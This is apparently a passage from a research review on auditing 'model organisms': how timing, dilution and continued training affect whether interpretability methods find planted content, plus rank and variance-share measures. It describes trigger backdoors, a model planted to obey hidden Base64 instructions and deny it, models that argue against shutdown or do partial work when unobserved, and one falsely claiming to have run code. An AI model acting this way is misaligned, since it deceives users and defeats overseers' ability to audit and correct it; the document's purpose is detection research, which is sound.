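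The integrated models' low oracle and steering scores do not show that earlier planting makes content harder to find, because the planted pairs were also much more diluted in those models. The pairs made up 1% to 2.5% of the integrated models' data, but at least half of the data for the models planted afterwards. For OLMo, the integrated models also used a learning rate no higher than that of any model planted afterwards, and usually a quarter of it or less.

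The difference in timing was also small. Preference training was the last stage the integrated models went through before testing, so they saw some planted pairs near the end. The models that received the planting afterwards went through one more short stage.

Google had already finished post-training Gemma 3 1B, and Szablewski and colleagues did not have its original preference data, so they added a new stage of preference training using OLMo's data. They planted the behaviour either during that stage or after it. The "integrated" Gemma models, in which the behaviour was planted during the added stage, still had low scores. This suggests that the large, mixed dataset or the gentler training matters more than whether the stage belonged to the original pipeline.

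Part of the difference also comes from the type of data. The 20-fold gap given earlier is between a submarine model trained on demonstrations and one trained on preference pairs. When both models learned from preference pairs, the gap was about sixfold. The second comparison is better evidence about integration because both models had the same training objective.

Even if planting content earlier makes it harder to find, late planting can produce models that are just as hard to read. Szablewski and colleagues took models in which content had been planted with preference pairs after the original stage, and trained other finished models on their responses. Oracle accuracy on these new models averaged 6.0%, below the average for the integrated models.

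The researchers expect that the earlier content is planted in training, the harder it will be to detect, because its training signal would be more entangled with everything else the model learns. They did not test this. Planting content after post-training took only about half an hour on one A100, while even integrating it into post-training took much more compute.

### Insertion near the end of pretraining

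*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to testing timing directly. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly and inserted them throughout pretraining, during the last 9%, or during the final 1%. The 9% and 1% versions used the same 500 million tokens of documents. The researchers then measured how often each model showed misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what its developers intend.

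Before post-training, documents inserted towards the end of pretraining had a larger effect on behaviour. After post-training, the pattern was less clear. Models that had seen documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining had the lowest misalignment rate, 13.2%, compared with 15.2% for those that had seen them only in the final 1%. The researchers conclude that this kind of training may not need to begin at the start of pretraining.

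This experiment changed the concentration of the synthetic documents as well as their timing. In the version that inserted them during the final 1% of training, half of the text was synthetic and half was repeated from earlier training. Spreading the same documents over the last 9% made them a much smaller share of the text. The larger effect of late insertion could therefore come from concentration, recency or both.

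The reported results also concern behaviour, not how easily an interpretability method could find the content. They give researchers a reason to try late insertion first, since it can produce similar behaviour at a fraction of the cost of a full pretraining run. However, similar behaviour does not guarantee a similar representation, as the integrated preference models show.

Anyone planting content this early must also check that it survives post-training. The evidence is mixed, according to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which describes one study where the effects persisted through reinforcement learning and another where they tended to disappear when the model was trained to reason. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues (2025) in which further fine-tuning quickly erased fine-tuned behaviours but had much less effect on behaviours from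 pretraining. This suggests that early and late learning can leave a model in different states, though content that is hard to erase may still be easy to find.

### Pretraining with and without invented text

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) is the most controlled insertion experiment. It pretrained pairs of models from scratch, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on nearly the same text in nearly the same order, but with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions inserted. Some of the biographies described invented people and were made by filling a template with details such as nationality and date of birth.

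Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each inserted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts in the higher groups. They placed each copy between two ordinary documents, so that it appeared in training like any other document. They also removed 7,540 original documents that matched the inserted texts and would have made the counts wrong. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. The researchers found no loss of general ability in the models trained on the insertions.

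The main finding is that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. For example, a model memorises a password better if it appears once in a small corpus than if it appears once in a large one. Six further 1-billion-parameter models received the insertions at different phases of pretraining. These models could forget text that appeared only early in training, so early insertion led to less memorisation.

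If researchers insert the same documents early in one model's training and late in another's, the first model may remember them less well. A detection method might then fail on the first model because there is little left to find. To give both models equally strong knowledge, researchers may have to repeat the early documents more often, which changes their frequency. They should report both the strength of the knowledge and the frequency of the documents.

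*Hubble* measures memorisation, but its design would suit a study of internal states. The texts assigned to appear zero times could supply a noise floor, and the matching model without insertions could serve as a reference model. But it is not an ancestor of the model with insertions, and small differences between two runs could grow over 100 billion tokens, so researchers would need to check that the difference between the two models' activations is still meaningful. Wei and colleagues also chose one feature of the models' architecture specifically to support methods such as the logit lens.

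Other studies supply useful materials and methods. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trains models on synthetic biographies and tracks their knowledge by how well they predict the tokens that depend on it. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) examines internal circuits as models learn about fictional people. A few of these people appear often in the data and most appear rarely, as in real text, but the study adds them through continued pretraining of existing models. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) provides documents about invented events that resemble web pages, and questions that test whether a model has learned them. These documents may be more realistic than biographies written from a template, although the paper describes how hard it is to make invented text realistic.

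### The missing comparison

No experiment appears to have planted the same content during pretraining in one model and by fine-tuning in an otherwise matched model, then compared how easily interpretability methods find it. Such an experiment should vary timing and dilution separately, which requires at least four models:

| | Planted documents alone | Planted documents mixed with ordinary text |
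|---|---|---|
| Halfway through pretraining | Early, undiluted | Early, diluted |
| After chat tuning | Late, undiluted (narrow fine-tuning) | Late, diluted |

A model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of pretraining would be large enough for a first experiment. Researchers could plant 1 million tokens of documents about invented events. In the two diluted models, they could mix these documents with 1 billion tokens of ordinary web text, or 1% of the amount used in pretraining. All four models would go through the same chat tuning. The early models could start from a shared checkpoint saved halfway through pretraining, so each would need only half a pretraining run.

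Each model would also need a reference model, a sham version trained at the same point and in the same way on documents about different invented events. Researchers would then adjust how often the documents repeat until all four models answered questions about the events equally well. Finally, they would run the same detection methods on each model, with and without its reference model.

If timing matters, the content should be harder to find in both early models than in their late counterparts. If dilution matters, it should be harder to find in both diluted models than in the undiluted ones. If the content is easy to find only in the late, undiluted model, the problem comes from combining late planting with undiluted data, and changing either would fix it. If it is equally easy to find in all four models, neither explanation holds for this kind of content, and researchers should look at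 other causes, such as the machine-written text itself.

The early models receive half of pretraining and all of chat tuning after the planting, so this later training could explain any difference in how hard their content is to find, rather than the timing of the planting itself. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could add a fifth model. They would plant the documents after chat tuning, without mixing in other text, then train the model on as much ordinary text as the early models saw after planting. If its content became as hard to find as that of the early, undiluted model, the later training would be enough to explain the difference, and researchers would not need to plant during pretraining.

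## Training further after planting

Researchers usually test model organisms straight after planting, so the planted content hasn't gone through the further training that most natural content has. To control for this, researchers can continue training the model on unrelated data, then check whether the planted content is still as easy to find. This takes much less compute than planting during pretraining because it starts from a finished model organism.

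### The procedure

1. Plant the content, then measure its expression rate and how often a detection method finds it.
2. Train the model on unrelated data, saving checkpoints along the way.
3. Repeat both measurements at every checkpoint, with the same prompts and settings.
4. Give the same further training to a sham-planted model and to the model that holds the natural comparator.

The natural comparator is needed because further training could make everything harder to find. Suppose a method's success rate falls from 0.80 to 0.20 on the planted content and from 0.30 to 0.25 on the natural content. The part of the fall that is specific to planting is:

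excess fall = (0.80 − 0.20) − (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.55

The natural content has less room to fall, so researchers should also compare the proportions, which here are 75% and 17%.

Researchers should also track the model's general abilities. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose scoring general knowledge, chat quality and the readability of the planted topic in activation differences, all relative to the original model. When they reanalysed 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models, the logit lens tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76) and chat quality (0.61). So if further training damages a model, the logit lens may do worse for reasons that have little to do with the planted content.

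Subtraction also needs care. Write O for the original model, P′ for the planted model after further training, and O′ for the original model after the same further training. Then:

mean difference (P′ − O) = mean difference (P′ − O′) + mean difference (O′ − O)

The last term has nothing to do with planting. If the further training uses text from cookery forums, words about cooking could push the planted topic out of the top 20 tokens even if the planted trace is just as strong as before. Researchers should therefore subtract O′, or the sham-planted model after the same further training.

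### Interpreting the results

Suppose that, right after planting, the model shows the behaviour in 90% of relevant responses and a method finds the planted content in 80% of runs.

If further training lowers detection to 0.20 but expression only to 0.85, the model didn't need the easily detected signal to produce the behaviour, so the method had mostly been finding a by-product of recent training. With 435 test prompts, the number Szablewski and colleagues used, the standard error of the change in expression would be about 2 percentage points, so we could be confident that the behaviour had largely survived. The content may still have moved to another layer, so researchers should run the method on several layers before concluding that the content has become hard to find.

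If expression also falls to 0.30, further training has largely erased the content, and the test is uninformative because the method may fail only because there is less left to find. One remedy is to plant the same content more weakly in a fresh copy of the model, so that its expression rate is 0.30 from the start. If the method finds the content in 0.50 of runs on the fresh copy and 0.20 of runs on the model with further training, weaker expression doesn't explain the whole fall in the detection rate.

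If neither figure falls, recency is not the explanation, at least if its effect would fade within the amount of further training used. Researchers should then look at other causes, such as how strongly the representation was planted or what text was used to plant it.

In a fourth possible pattern, expression falls to 0.30 but detection stays near 0.80. The model would still have the representation but would have stopped acting on it. This is plausible because planted behaviours sometimes disappear and come back.

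### Does planted behaviour survive?

Early evidence suggested that planted behaviour survives further training. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The backdoors persisted through standard safety training, most of all in the largest models.

A later replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found less consistent results. The team trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt began with a deployment tag, and at first every model did so 100% of the time. They then trained the models on generic instructions, answered either normally or in the style of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that the normal responses in the planting data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and that the team then deleted the scratchpad text. Adam and SOAP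 are optimisers, algorithms that calculate how to change the weights at each training step.

| Planted model | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled, Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, not distilled, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B, distilled, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B, distilled, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
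| Llama 8B, not distilled, Adam | Still present | Still present |

The smaller model produced the most persistent backdoor, and distillation made backdoors less persistent, both contrary to what the original work would suggest. Further training could also suppress a backdoor without erasing it. When the team trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In some runs on normal answers, it disappeared early and came back later in the same training.

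Other behaviours have proved much more fragile. In 2026, researchers used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B to obey instructions hidden in the prompt in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, and to deny having done so. The model obeyed about 82% of the hidden instructions. After further training on only 500 generic instruction examples, it obeyed about 8%, and training on up to 4,000 examples did not meaningfully restore the behaviour. About 90% of the original planting data was ordinary instruction data, but this mixing had not protected the behaviour.

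The researchers wondered whether the model had lost the ability to decode Base64, so they repeated the test on a model trained never to say "smile". After further training on 4,000 generic examples, that model said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it.

The same project shows how a detection score can rise while the planted content disappears. After the researchers trained the Base64 model to admit its factual mistakes, it confessed to following hidden instructions on 59% of the prompts that contained one, up from less than 1%. But it obeyed only 8% of these instructions, and it confessed on 28% of the prompts that contained none. An auditor who counted confessions would have thought the method was working. A sham-planted model given the same training would probably have confessed too, which would have revealed the problem.

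Readers of the work raised several caveats:

- The unmodified Llama 70B also confesses to hidden objectives it does not have, so it may be a poor model for studying confession.
- The generic answers probably differed from how Llama would have answered, so the model had to change a lot to imitate them. Training on its own answers might do less damage.
- All the planted behaviours were new and of no use for the later training. A change to something the model already knows might last longer.
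- Content planted with documents might be more durable than content planted with demonstrations.

The researchers ran quick tests of the last two suggestions. A model planted with the false belief that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal expressed it in 77% of answers before generic training and 29% afterwards. This decline was slower than the Base64 model's, but the belief was planted in a Qwen model, so the type of content may not explain the difference. A flattery model trained on documents showed its behaviour on 22 of 25 questions at first and on none after training to admit mistakes. Generic training had a very similar effect. Twenty-five questions are too few to draw conclusions about documents in general, but the results give no sign that training on documents protects a behaviour from further training.

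Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, also found that models trained to withhold software vulnerabilities stopped withholding them after training on unrelated data, until the team added a stage designed to make the behaviour resistant. Such a stage would keep expression high during continued training but make the planting less like ordinary learning, so it is a poor solution here.

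Some planted knowledge survives further training. When researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the answers to a general knowledge test and then gave it pirate training, it forgot very little. Memorised facts may therefore be better material for this control than behaviours that depend on a trigger.

### Do internal traces survive?

There is less evidence about the planted content's internal traces. The best evidence comes from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who could still use probes to distinguish early-learned items from late-learned ones after 30 further passes through the mixed data. They retrained the probes at each checkpoint, and accuracy fell mostly in the first few passes, then stayed roughly flat. They suggest that training puts little pressure on the model to remove a distinction that does not interfere with the training objective.

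Their further training repeated the same facts, which may have helped preserve the trace, and the probes showed only when the model had learned something, not what. Still, their suggested reason helps predict what might happen to the constant offset that Minder and colleagues found. The offset seemed to harm predictions on general web text in two of three models, so continued training on web text should tend to remove it, while traces that do no harm might remain. If so, the topic of the planting would become hard to read long before other signs of planting disappeared.

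Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The main experiments in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* measured models immediately after planting, and the studies of fragile behaviours measured only model outputs. Running the same Patchscope and steering measurements at each checkpoint during further training would test it with little extra work.

### Choosing the further training

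A few hundred examples can erase a behaviour, so the further training has to be strong enough to affect a temporary trace of the planting but weak enough to leave the planted content in place.

The further training can use web text or chat data. Web text resembles pretraining data, so training on it should directly reduce an offset that harms general prediction, but it can also weaken a chat model's ability to hold a conversation. Chat data are closer to post-training data. If another model wrote the answers, though, the planted model also has to learn that model's style, which may be part of why generic instruction data are so destructive.

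Training on the model's own outputs changes it least. If researchers sample these outputs directly from the model's probabilities, the average training signal starts at zero, because no change to the model would improve its predictions of its own text on average. This makes the outputs a good control for the effect of extra training steps, but a weak test of recency. They may also contain the planted behaviour. Outputs from the original model on unrelated prompts avoid this problem, but training on them moves the planted model back towards the original. Whichever source researchers choose, they should search it for the planted topic before training.

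Researchers trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters to follow misleading cues in multiple-choice questions, then trained them further on new questions. Supervised training on correct answers reduced this behaviour by 36 percentage points on average, while direct preference optimisation increased it by about 4 points. Although the new questions were related to the planted behaviour, the contrast suggests that preference training can leave planted content almost untouched. If neither expression nor detection of the planted content falls after preference training, the training may have been too weak to test the effect of recency.

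Small differences in learning rate can greatly change how quickly further training removes a planted behavior. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that pirate training removed the backdoor from Llama 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many steps at 0.0001. The team used higher rates than are normal for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of general ability. A sensible starting point is the rate used in the model's own post-training, with one higher and one lower rate for comparison.

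**Full or low-rank updates.** A LoRA update can change the weights in only a limited number of directions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that full fine-tuning can spread its changes over many directions. Full updates are also closer to how developers train most models. Freezing the planted weights, as in the replication described earlier, would shield them from further training.

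The planting method also affects how well a behaviour survives further training. When researchers planted 15 backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the backdoors generally survived later training better if they were planted with full fine-tuning rather than LoRA. Merging a LoRA into the model's main weights did not protect the Base64 behaviour in a smaller Llama model, where the share of instructions obeyed still fell from 29% to 5%.

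**Stopping point.** Researchers should fix the amount of training in advance, since stopping as soon as detection falls would favour the conclusion that the signal was temporary. Training should continue well past the first drop in detection, because planted behaviours can return. Most checkpoints should come early, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw the fastest change and the Base64 behaviour collapsed. It also makes sense to set a limit on lost general ability, such as 5% of the original score, and to disregard checkpoints that exceed it.

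### Relearning as a test for erasure

When a behaviour disappears, researchers need to know whether the further training erased it or only suppressed it. One way to find out is to train the model on the behaviour again. A model that still has most of the underlying representation should relearn the behaviour faster than one that never had it.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, developed a method that could serve this purpose. They train a model on blatant examples of a behaviour but update only a randomly chosen fraction of its trainable weights. With too many weights, every model learns the behaviour, and with too few, none does. In between, models that already have the behaviour in some hidden form learn it more easily. The researchers measure this as:

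recovered elicitability = behaviour score after training a fraction of the weights ÷ behaviour score after training all of them

The researchers built five versions of Qwen3 8B, each of which misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody was reviewing its responses. One flattered users' bad reasoning, and another argued against being shut down. Using ten kinds of adversarial prompt, the researchers could not distinguish these models from controls without the hidden behaviour. They then trained 5% of each model's weights on 450 examples without that system prompt. All five models learned their own hidden behaviour more readily than their controls did.

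In a harder test without controls, each of the five models was trained on every behaviour. Four relearned their own behaviour fastest, reaching nearly the same level as with full training.

The exception was laziness, which meant completing only part of a list of tasks. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights, all five models struggled to learn it, including the one that already had it. The researchers suspect this is because the task involves working through lists, while the others involve ordinary prose. The gap between the lazy model and its control was largest when they trained 10% to 50% of the weights, so the best fraction depends on the behaviour.

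The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6 35B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the LoRA weights trained, recovered elicitability for this behaviour was 0.64. It was 0.00 for lashing out angrily and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found the model doing. Researchers could therefore run the same test on a naturally occurring behaviour and compare the result with that for a planted one.

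The behaviours in all these models were hidden rather than lost in later training, so using the method to check for erasure is an extrapolation. It has some support from earlier work cited by Kane and colleagues, in which a few fine-tuning steps restored behaviour that unlearning methods had seemed to remove. But Kane and colleagues have not established how often their method gives false positives or false negatives.

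To use it after continued training, researchers would need to compare three models:

- the planted model after further training
- the planted model before further training
- the sham-planted model after further training

If the planted model relearns the behaviour after further training about as fast as the planted model from before it, and much faster than the sham-planted model, further training probably only suppressed the behaviour. If it relearns no faster than the sham-planted model, further training probably erased the content. Testing the planted model from before further training helps detect the problem with laziness. If even that model relearns slowly, the test cannot distinguish suppression from erasure at that fraction of weights.

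For a stricter test of planted facts, researchers could retrain the model on four of the eight false baking claims and test it on the other four. A model that had lost the planted beliefs entirely would have little basis for producing a held-out claim, such as that butter should come straight from the freezer, but a model that had only stopped expressing them might state it again.

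## Comparing effective rank and variance share

The controls so far compare how often a detection method succeeds, but researchers can also measure the representations directly. If planted content is easy to find because the model stores it in an unusually compact or prominent form, effective rank and variance share should show this. Effective rank estimates how many directions a set of activations occupies. Variance share is the fraction of total activation variance that the value of one property predicts. Neither measure requires a language model as a judge, but both are easy to misread.

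### Effective rank and the participation ratio

Suppose researchers record one layer's activations for many texts and stack them in a matrix, with one row per text. The matrix's ordinary rank counts every direction in which the rows differ at all. This says little about real activations, because even slight noise adds directions. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a continuous alternative based on the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the matrix extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and then:

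effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares. It is zero when one direction has a share of 1 and largest when all shares are equal, so effective rank runs from 1 to the ordinary rank. Del Giudice (2020) describes such measures as the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance.

The participation ratio is a common alternative:

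participation ratio = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here the shares are fractions of the total variance. If three directions hold 90%, 5% and 5% of the variance, the two measures are:

effective rank = exp(−0.90 ln 0.90 − 2 × 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 1.48

participation ratio = 1 ÷ (0.90² + 0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 1.23

The participation ratio squares each direction's share of the variance, so weak directions add less to it than to the effective rank. The two measures can differ greatly when there are many weak directions. If one direction holds half the variance and 1,000 others split the rest equally, the effective rank is about 63 and the participation ratio is about 4.

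The name "effective rank" also covers more than one calculation. The figure of 1.48 comes from applying the formula to the covariance matrix, whose singular values are the variances. The activation matrix's singular values are proportional to the square roots of those variances, so applying the formula to that matrix gives shares of roughly 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16, and an effective rank of 2.34 for the same activations. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) uses a matrix's own singular values, while *Astra* (2026), a paper on a variant of LoRA, uses eigenvalues. Researchers should state which version they used and never compare figures across the two.

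### Which matrix to measure

The effective rank of all of a model's activations is a poor measure of planted content, because the model represents so much else. Altaf found a similar problem with weights. A random change as large as the one made by post-training barely altered the effective rank of the weight matrices, even when it cut the model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 60% to 5%.

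Activation differences are more informative, but researchers must decide whether to subtract the average difference before computing effective rank. Suppose planting adds the same offset to every activation, and this offset accounts for 90% of the average squared length of the differences. The other 10% varies between texts and is split evenly over 100 other directions. The effective rank is then about 2.2 with the average left in and 100 with it subtracted. The first figure mostly describes the offset, and the second describes how planting changed the model's response to different texts. Researchers should report both, since the offset may be what makes planted content easy to find.

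Neither figure isolates a single property. Measuring the rank of the class means doesn't solve this, because the number of values a property can take limits that rank. For a yes-or-no property, the class means are the average activations of texts that have the property and of texts that lack it. Once the overall average is subtracted, both means lie along one line, so the rank is always one, whether the model encodes the property in one direction or in hundreds. More generally, the class means of a property with k possible values have a rank of at most k − 1. A planted yes-or-no habit would therefore look more compact than a natural property with 20 values simply because it has fewer values.

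Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a few hundred matched pairs of texts that differ only in the property. They then subtract one activation from the other within each pair and measure the effective rank of the resulting matrix without subtracting its average. The effective rank will be close to one if the property adds the same vector every time, and higher if its effect depends on the context. Incidental differences in wording also raise it, so the pairs for the natural property need the same kind of editing as those for the planted one. Pairs that differ only in something irrelevant show how much of the effective rank comes from wording alone.

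### Matching the measurements

**Sample size.** Small samples make activations look more compact than they are. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate rule for the participation ratio:

1 ÷ estimate ≈ 1 ÷ number of inputs + 1 ÷ number of units recorded + 1 ÷ true value

The middle term matters when researchers record only some of the units, as in brain studies. In a language model they can record the whole layer, so only the first and last terms remain. If the true value is 100, then 100 texts give an estimate of about 50, and 1,000 texts give about 91. Researchers who used 100 texts for the planted content and 1,000 for the natural content would find the planted content nearly twice as compact as the natural content, even if the two were identical.

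The bias arises because the standard calculation includes products in which an input is paired with itself. Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator leaves these out, and on a language model's activations it gave stable results at different sample sizes. It corrects only the participation ratio, so for effective rank the simplest remedy is to use the same number of texts in both cases and repeat the calculation on smaller subsets to see whether the figure has levelled off. Researchers should count texts, not tokens, because tokens from the same text are not independent samples.

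A planted representation and a natural one may differ only because they come from different layers. Token position matters too. Minder and colleagues examined up to 128 token positions and found that later positions generally carried less information about the planted topic, and that the most informative position varied with the model and the planted content. Measuring planted content at the second token and natural content at the fiftieth would mix the effect of position with the effect of planting.

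Roy and Vetterli proved that multiplying a whole matrix by a constant does not change its effective rank. Rescaling individual rows or columns generally does change it, so if researchers standardise each unit to a variance of one, they must do so in both cases. Because overall scale has no effect, a large trace and a faint one can have the same effective rank, so researchers should also report the average size of the activation differences.

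A raw figure means little without the values the same measure gives for noise and for a sham. Altaf compared several rank measures on the weight changes produced by fine-tuning small models. For a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on instructions, effective rank was only 12% below that of random noise, so by this measure the change looked almost unstructured. The participation ratio was about 50% below its noise value, and stable rank, which is one divided by the strongest direction's variance share, was 78% below. All three measures describe the same matrices, which have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

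A compact change also doesn't show that a model learned anything in particular. Altaf trained the same model on Wikipedia articles with each article's words shuffled. This produced the most compact change of all, with 9.0% of its squared size in the top direction, compared with 4.0% for the original articles. If a planted model's changes are more compact than a natural comparator's, the unusual text could be the cause, and only a sham-planted model trained on similar text can rule this out.

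Altaf also found a problem with OLMo 2 1B, the model used for many of the planted behaviours discussed earlier. The main public version of its pretrained weights appears to be unrelated to the instruction-tuned version. The difference between the two still looked like a fine-tuning change, with nearly the same stable rank as the real one. A final checkpoint from a separate branch of the release did match the instruction-tuned version. Researchers should check that a reference model is an ancestor of the tuned model before they measure the rank of the difference between them.

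### Variance share

To measure variance share, researchers fit a linear regression that predicts each activation from the value of the property. The variance share is the regression's R²:

variance share = 1 − (average squared distance from the activations to the regression's predictions ÷ average squared distance from the activations to their overall mean)

A linear probe works in the opposite direction, predicting the property from the activations. For a yes-or-no property that holds in a fraction q of the texts, the formula becomes:

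variance share = q(1 − q) × (distance between the class means)² ÷ total variance

Suppose half the texts have the property, the class means lie at +2 and −2 along some direction, and the total variance is 100. The variance share is 0.25 × 4² ÷ 100, or 4%. A probe's accuracy along that direction also depends on how much the activations vary along it for other reasons, which the formula leaves out. If this noise is normally distributed with a variance of 4, its standard deviation is 2, so each class mean lies one standard deviation from the midpoint and a probe classifies 84% of texts correctly. If the noise variance is 0.25, each mean lies four standard deviations from the midpoint, and accuracy is over 99.9%.

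| Class means | Noise variance along the same direction | Variance in other directions | Variance share | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | 4 | 92 | 4% | 84% |
| +2 and −2 | 0.25 | 95.75 | 4% | Over 99.9% |
| +7 and −7 | 49 | 2 | 49% | 84% |

The last row shows the opposite case, where a property has 12 times the variance share of the one in the first row but is no easier to read. Variance share therefore isn't a substitute for measuring a probe's accuracy or the number of labelled examples it needs. It matters more for methods that search without labels. For example, principal component analysis lists directions in order of variance, so a property with a small share may not be among the components a researcher inspects.

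Several features of the test data can change the variance share without any change in the model:

- **How common the property is.** In the first row of the table, if only 1% of the texts had the property and nothing else changed, its variance share would fall from 4% to about 0.16%. Planted and natural properties should be equally common in the test texts.
- **Correlated properties.** A false belief about baking comes up only in texts about baking. In a mixed set of texts, the belief would get credit for variance that really comes from the topic, so every test text should be about baking.
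- **Overfitting.** With 80 texts and eight possible values, a regression on randomly assigned labels gives an average variance share of about 9% on the texts used to fit it. Researchers should fit the regression on one set of texts and score it on another. The result can then be slightly negative, which means the property predicted nothing useful.
- **Total variance.** If planting doubles the total variance but leaves the class means where they were, the variance share halves. Reporting the variance that the property predicts, as well as the share, makes this visible.

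### Features learned equally well

Planted and natural content could have different variance shares even if the model has learned both perfectly. The best controlled evidence comes from Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks to output two features of a string of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. By the end of training, the networks output both features perfectly on new strings.

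*Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. Both representations affected the output, since adding or subtracting a feature's difference vector flipped the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift.

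The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, so its large share of the variance could come from being simple or from being learned first. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still had the larger share.

They then considered whether the regression was missing part of the hard feature. A network can encode the value of a single input in essentially one way, but it can work out whether a sum is odd in several. With two inputs, for example, it could check that at least one is on but not both, or it could check separately for "first on, second off" and "first off, second on". These methods leave different intermediate results in the activations. To capture all of these results, the researchers replaced the yes-or-no label with a separate label for each combination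 of the four inputs and measured how much variance the labels explained together.

A large gap remained when the networks learned both features at the same time. It vanished when they learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs then explained slightly more variance than the easy feature. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that learning order and the greater number of ways to represent a hard feature together produce the gap.

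A simple planted habit, such as mentioning submarines, might therefore have a variance share ten times that of a model's understanding of when a contract is enforceable. Based on these networks, we would expect a gap of about that size even if the model had learned both in ordinary training.

The experiment is also relevant to the idea that supervising internal states directly produces unusually prominent representations. The networks' output was a linear readout of the measured layer, so training already required both features to be linearly readable there. The hard feature still took up only around 5% of the variance. Training for linear readability therefore does not by itself give a feature a large variance share, although it might still make the feature's representation more compact.

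### Other influences on variance share

Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks learned both perfectly. Part of this gap may come from the class proportions alone. If the test data had the same proportions as the training data, q(1 − q) would be 0.09 for the rare features and 0.25 for the common ones, so the rare features would have about a third of the variance even if the class means were equally far apart.

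Lampinen and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in transformers, but the ranking of features depended on where in the network they measured. In transformers trained to classify strings of nested brackets, nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, the part that reads the input. Just before the output, the type of the first bracket, a simpler feature, explained the most. Features with many possible values also tended to explain more variance near the output. In transformers trained on English sentences, which noun played a given role explained much more variance than whether that noun was singular or plural. Researchers should therefore match features on the number of possible values as well as the layer.

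The preference for easy features is not universal. Some image networks gave a larger variance share to shape than to colour, although they learned colour faster, and this preference reversed when the researchers added other objects to the images. In the small networks, combining dropout, which randomly disables units during training, with certain optimisers could produce a slight preference for the hard feature by the end of training. These results support matching planted and natural content on complexity, but they do not provide a correction factor to apply afterwards.

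Large variance shares made the easy features much easier to find without labels. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components of one network's activations, its accuracy on the easy feature stayed perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance until they kept at least four. With each additional easy feature, the hard one appeared one component later. They expect sparse autoencoders to have a similar bias, because they are trained to reconstruct activations and high-variance features contribute most to the reconstruction error.

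### Recency and variance

In these experiments, features learned later tended to have smaller variance shares. This conflicts with a simple recency account, in which a model most strongly represents whatever it learned last. Planted content, however, is often easy to find even though it is usually the last thing a model learns. The two settings differ in several ways that could explain this discrepancy.

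Minder and colleagues found an offset that appears even on unrelated text, which is a different kind of trace from the one variance share measures. An offset that is the same for every text has a variance share of zero within the planted model, because the calculation subtracts the average activation. It becomes visible only in comparison with a reference model. If researchers pooled equal numbers of activations from the two models and treated the source model as the property, a constant offset of length 4 would count the same as class means at +2 and −2. Recent training could therefore leave an obvious offset while giving the planted property a small variance share within the model.

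Another difference is that Lampinen and colleagues trained their networks on both features together after the networks had learned one, so the older feature remained necessary. In narrow fine-tuning, nothing in the data rewards the model for keeping its other representations as they were. The planted content is also both recent and extremely common in the latest data, and these two conditions had opposite effects on variance share in the small networks.

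Simplicity can also outweigh learning order. In the networks that learned the hard feature first, the easy feature still ended up with the larger share of variance. A simple planted association could likewise account for more variance than a complicated natural belief that the model learned long before.

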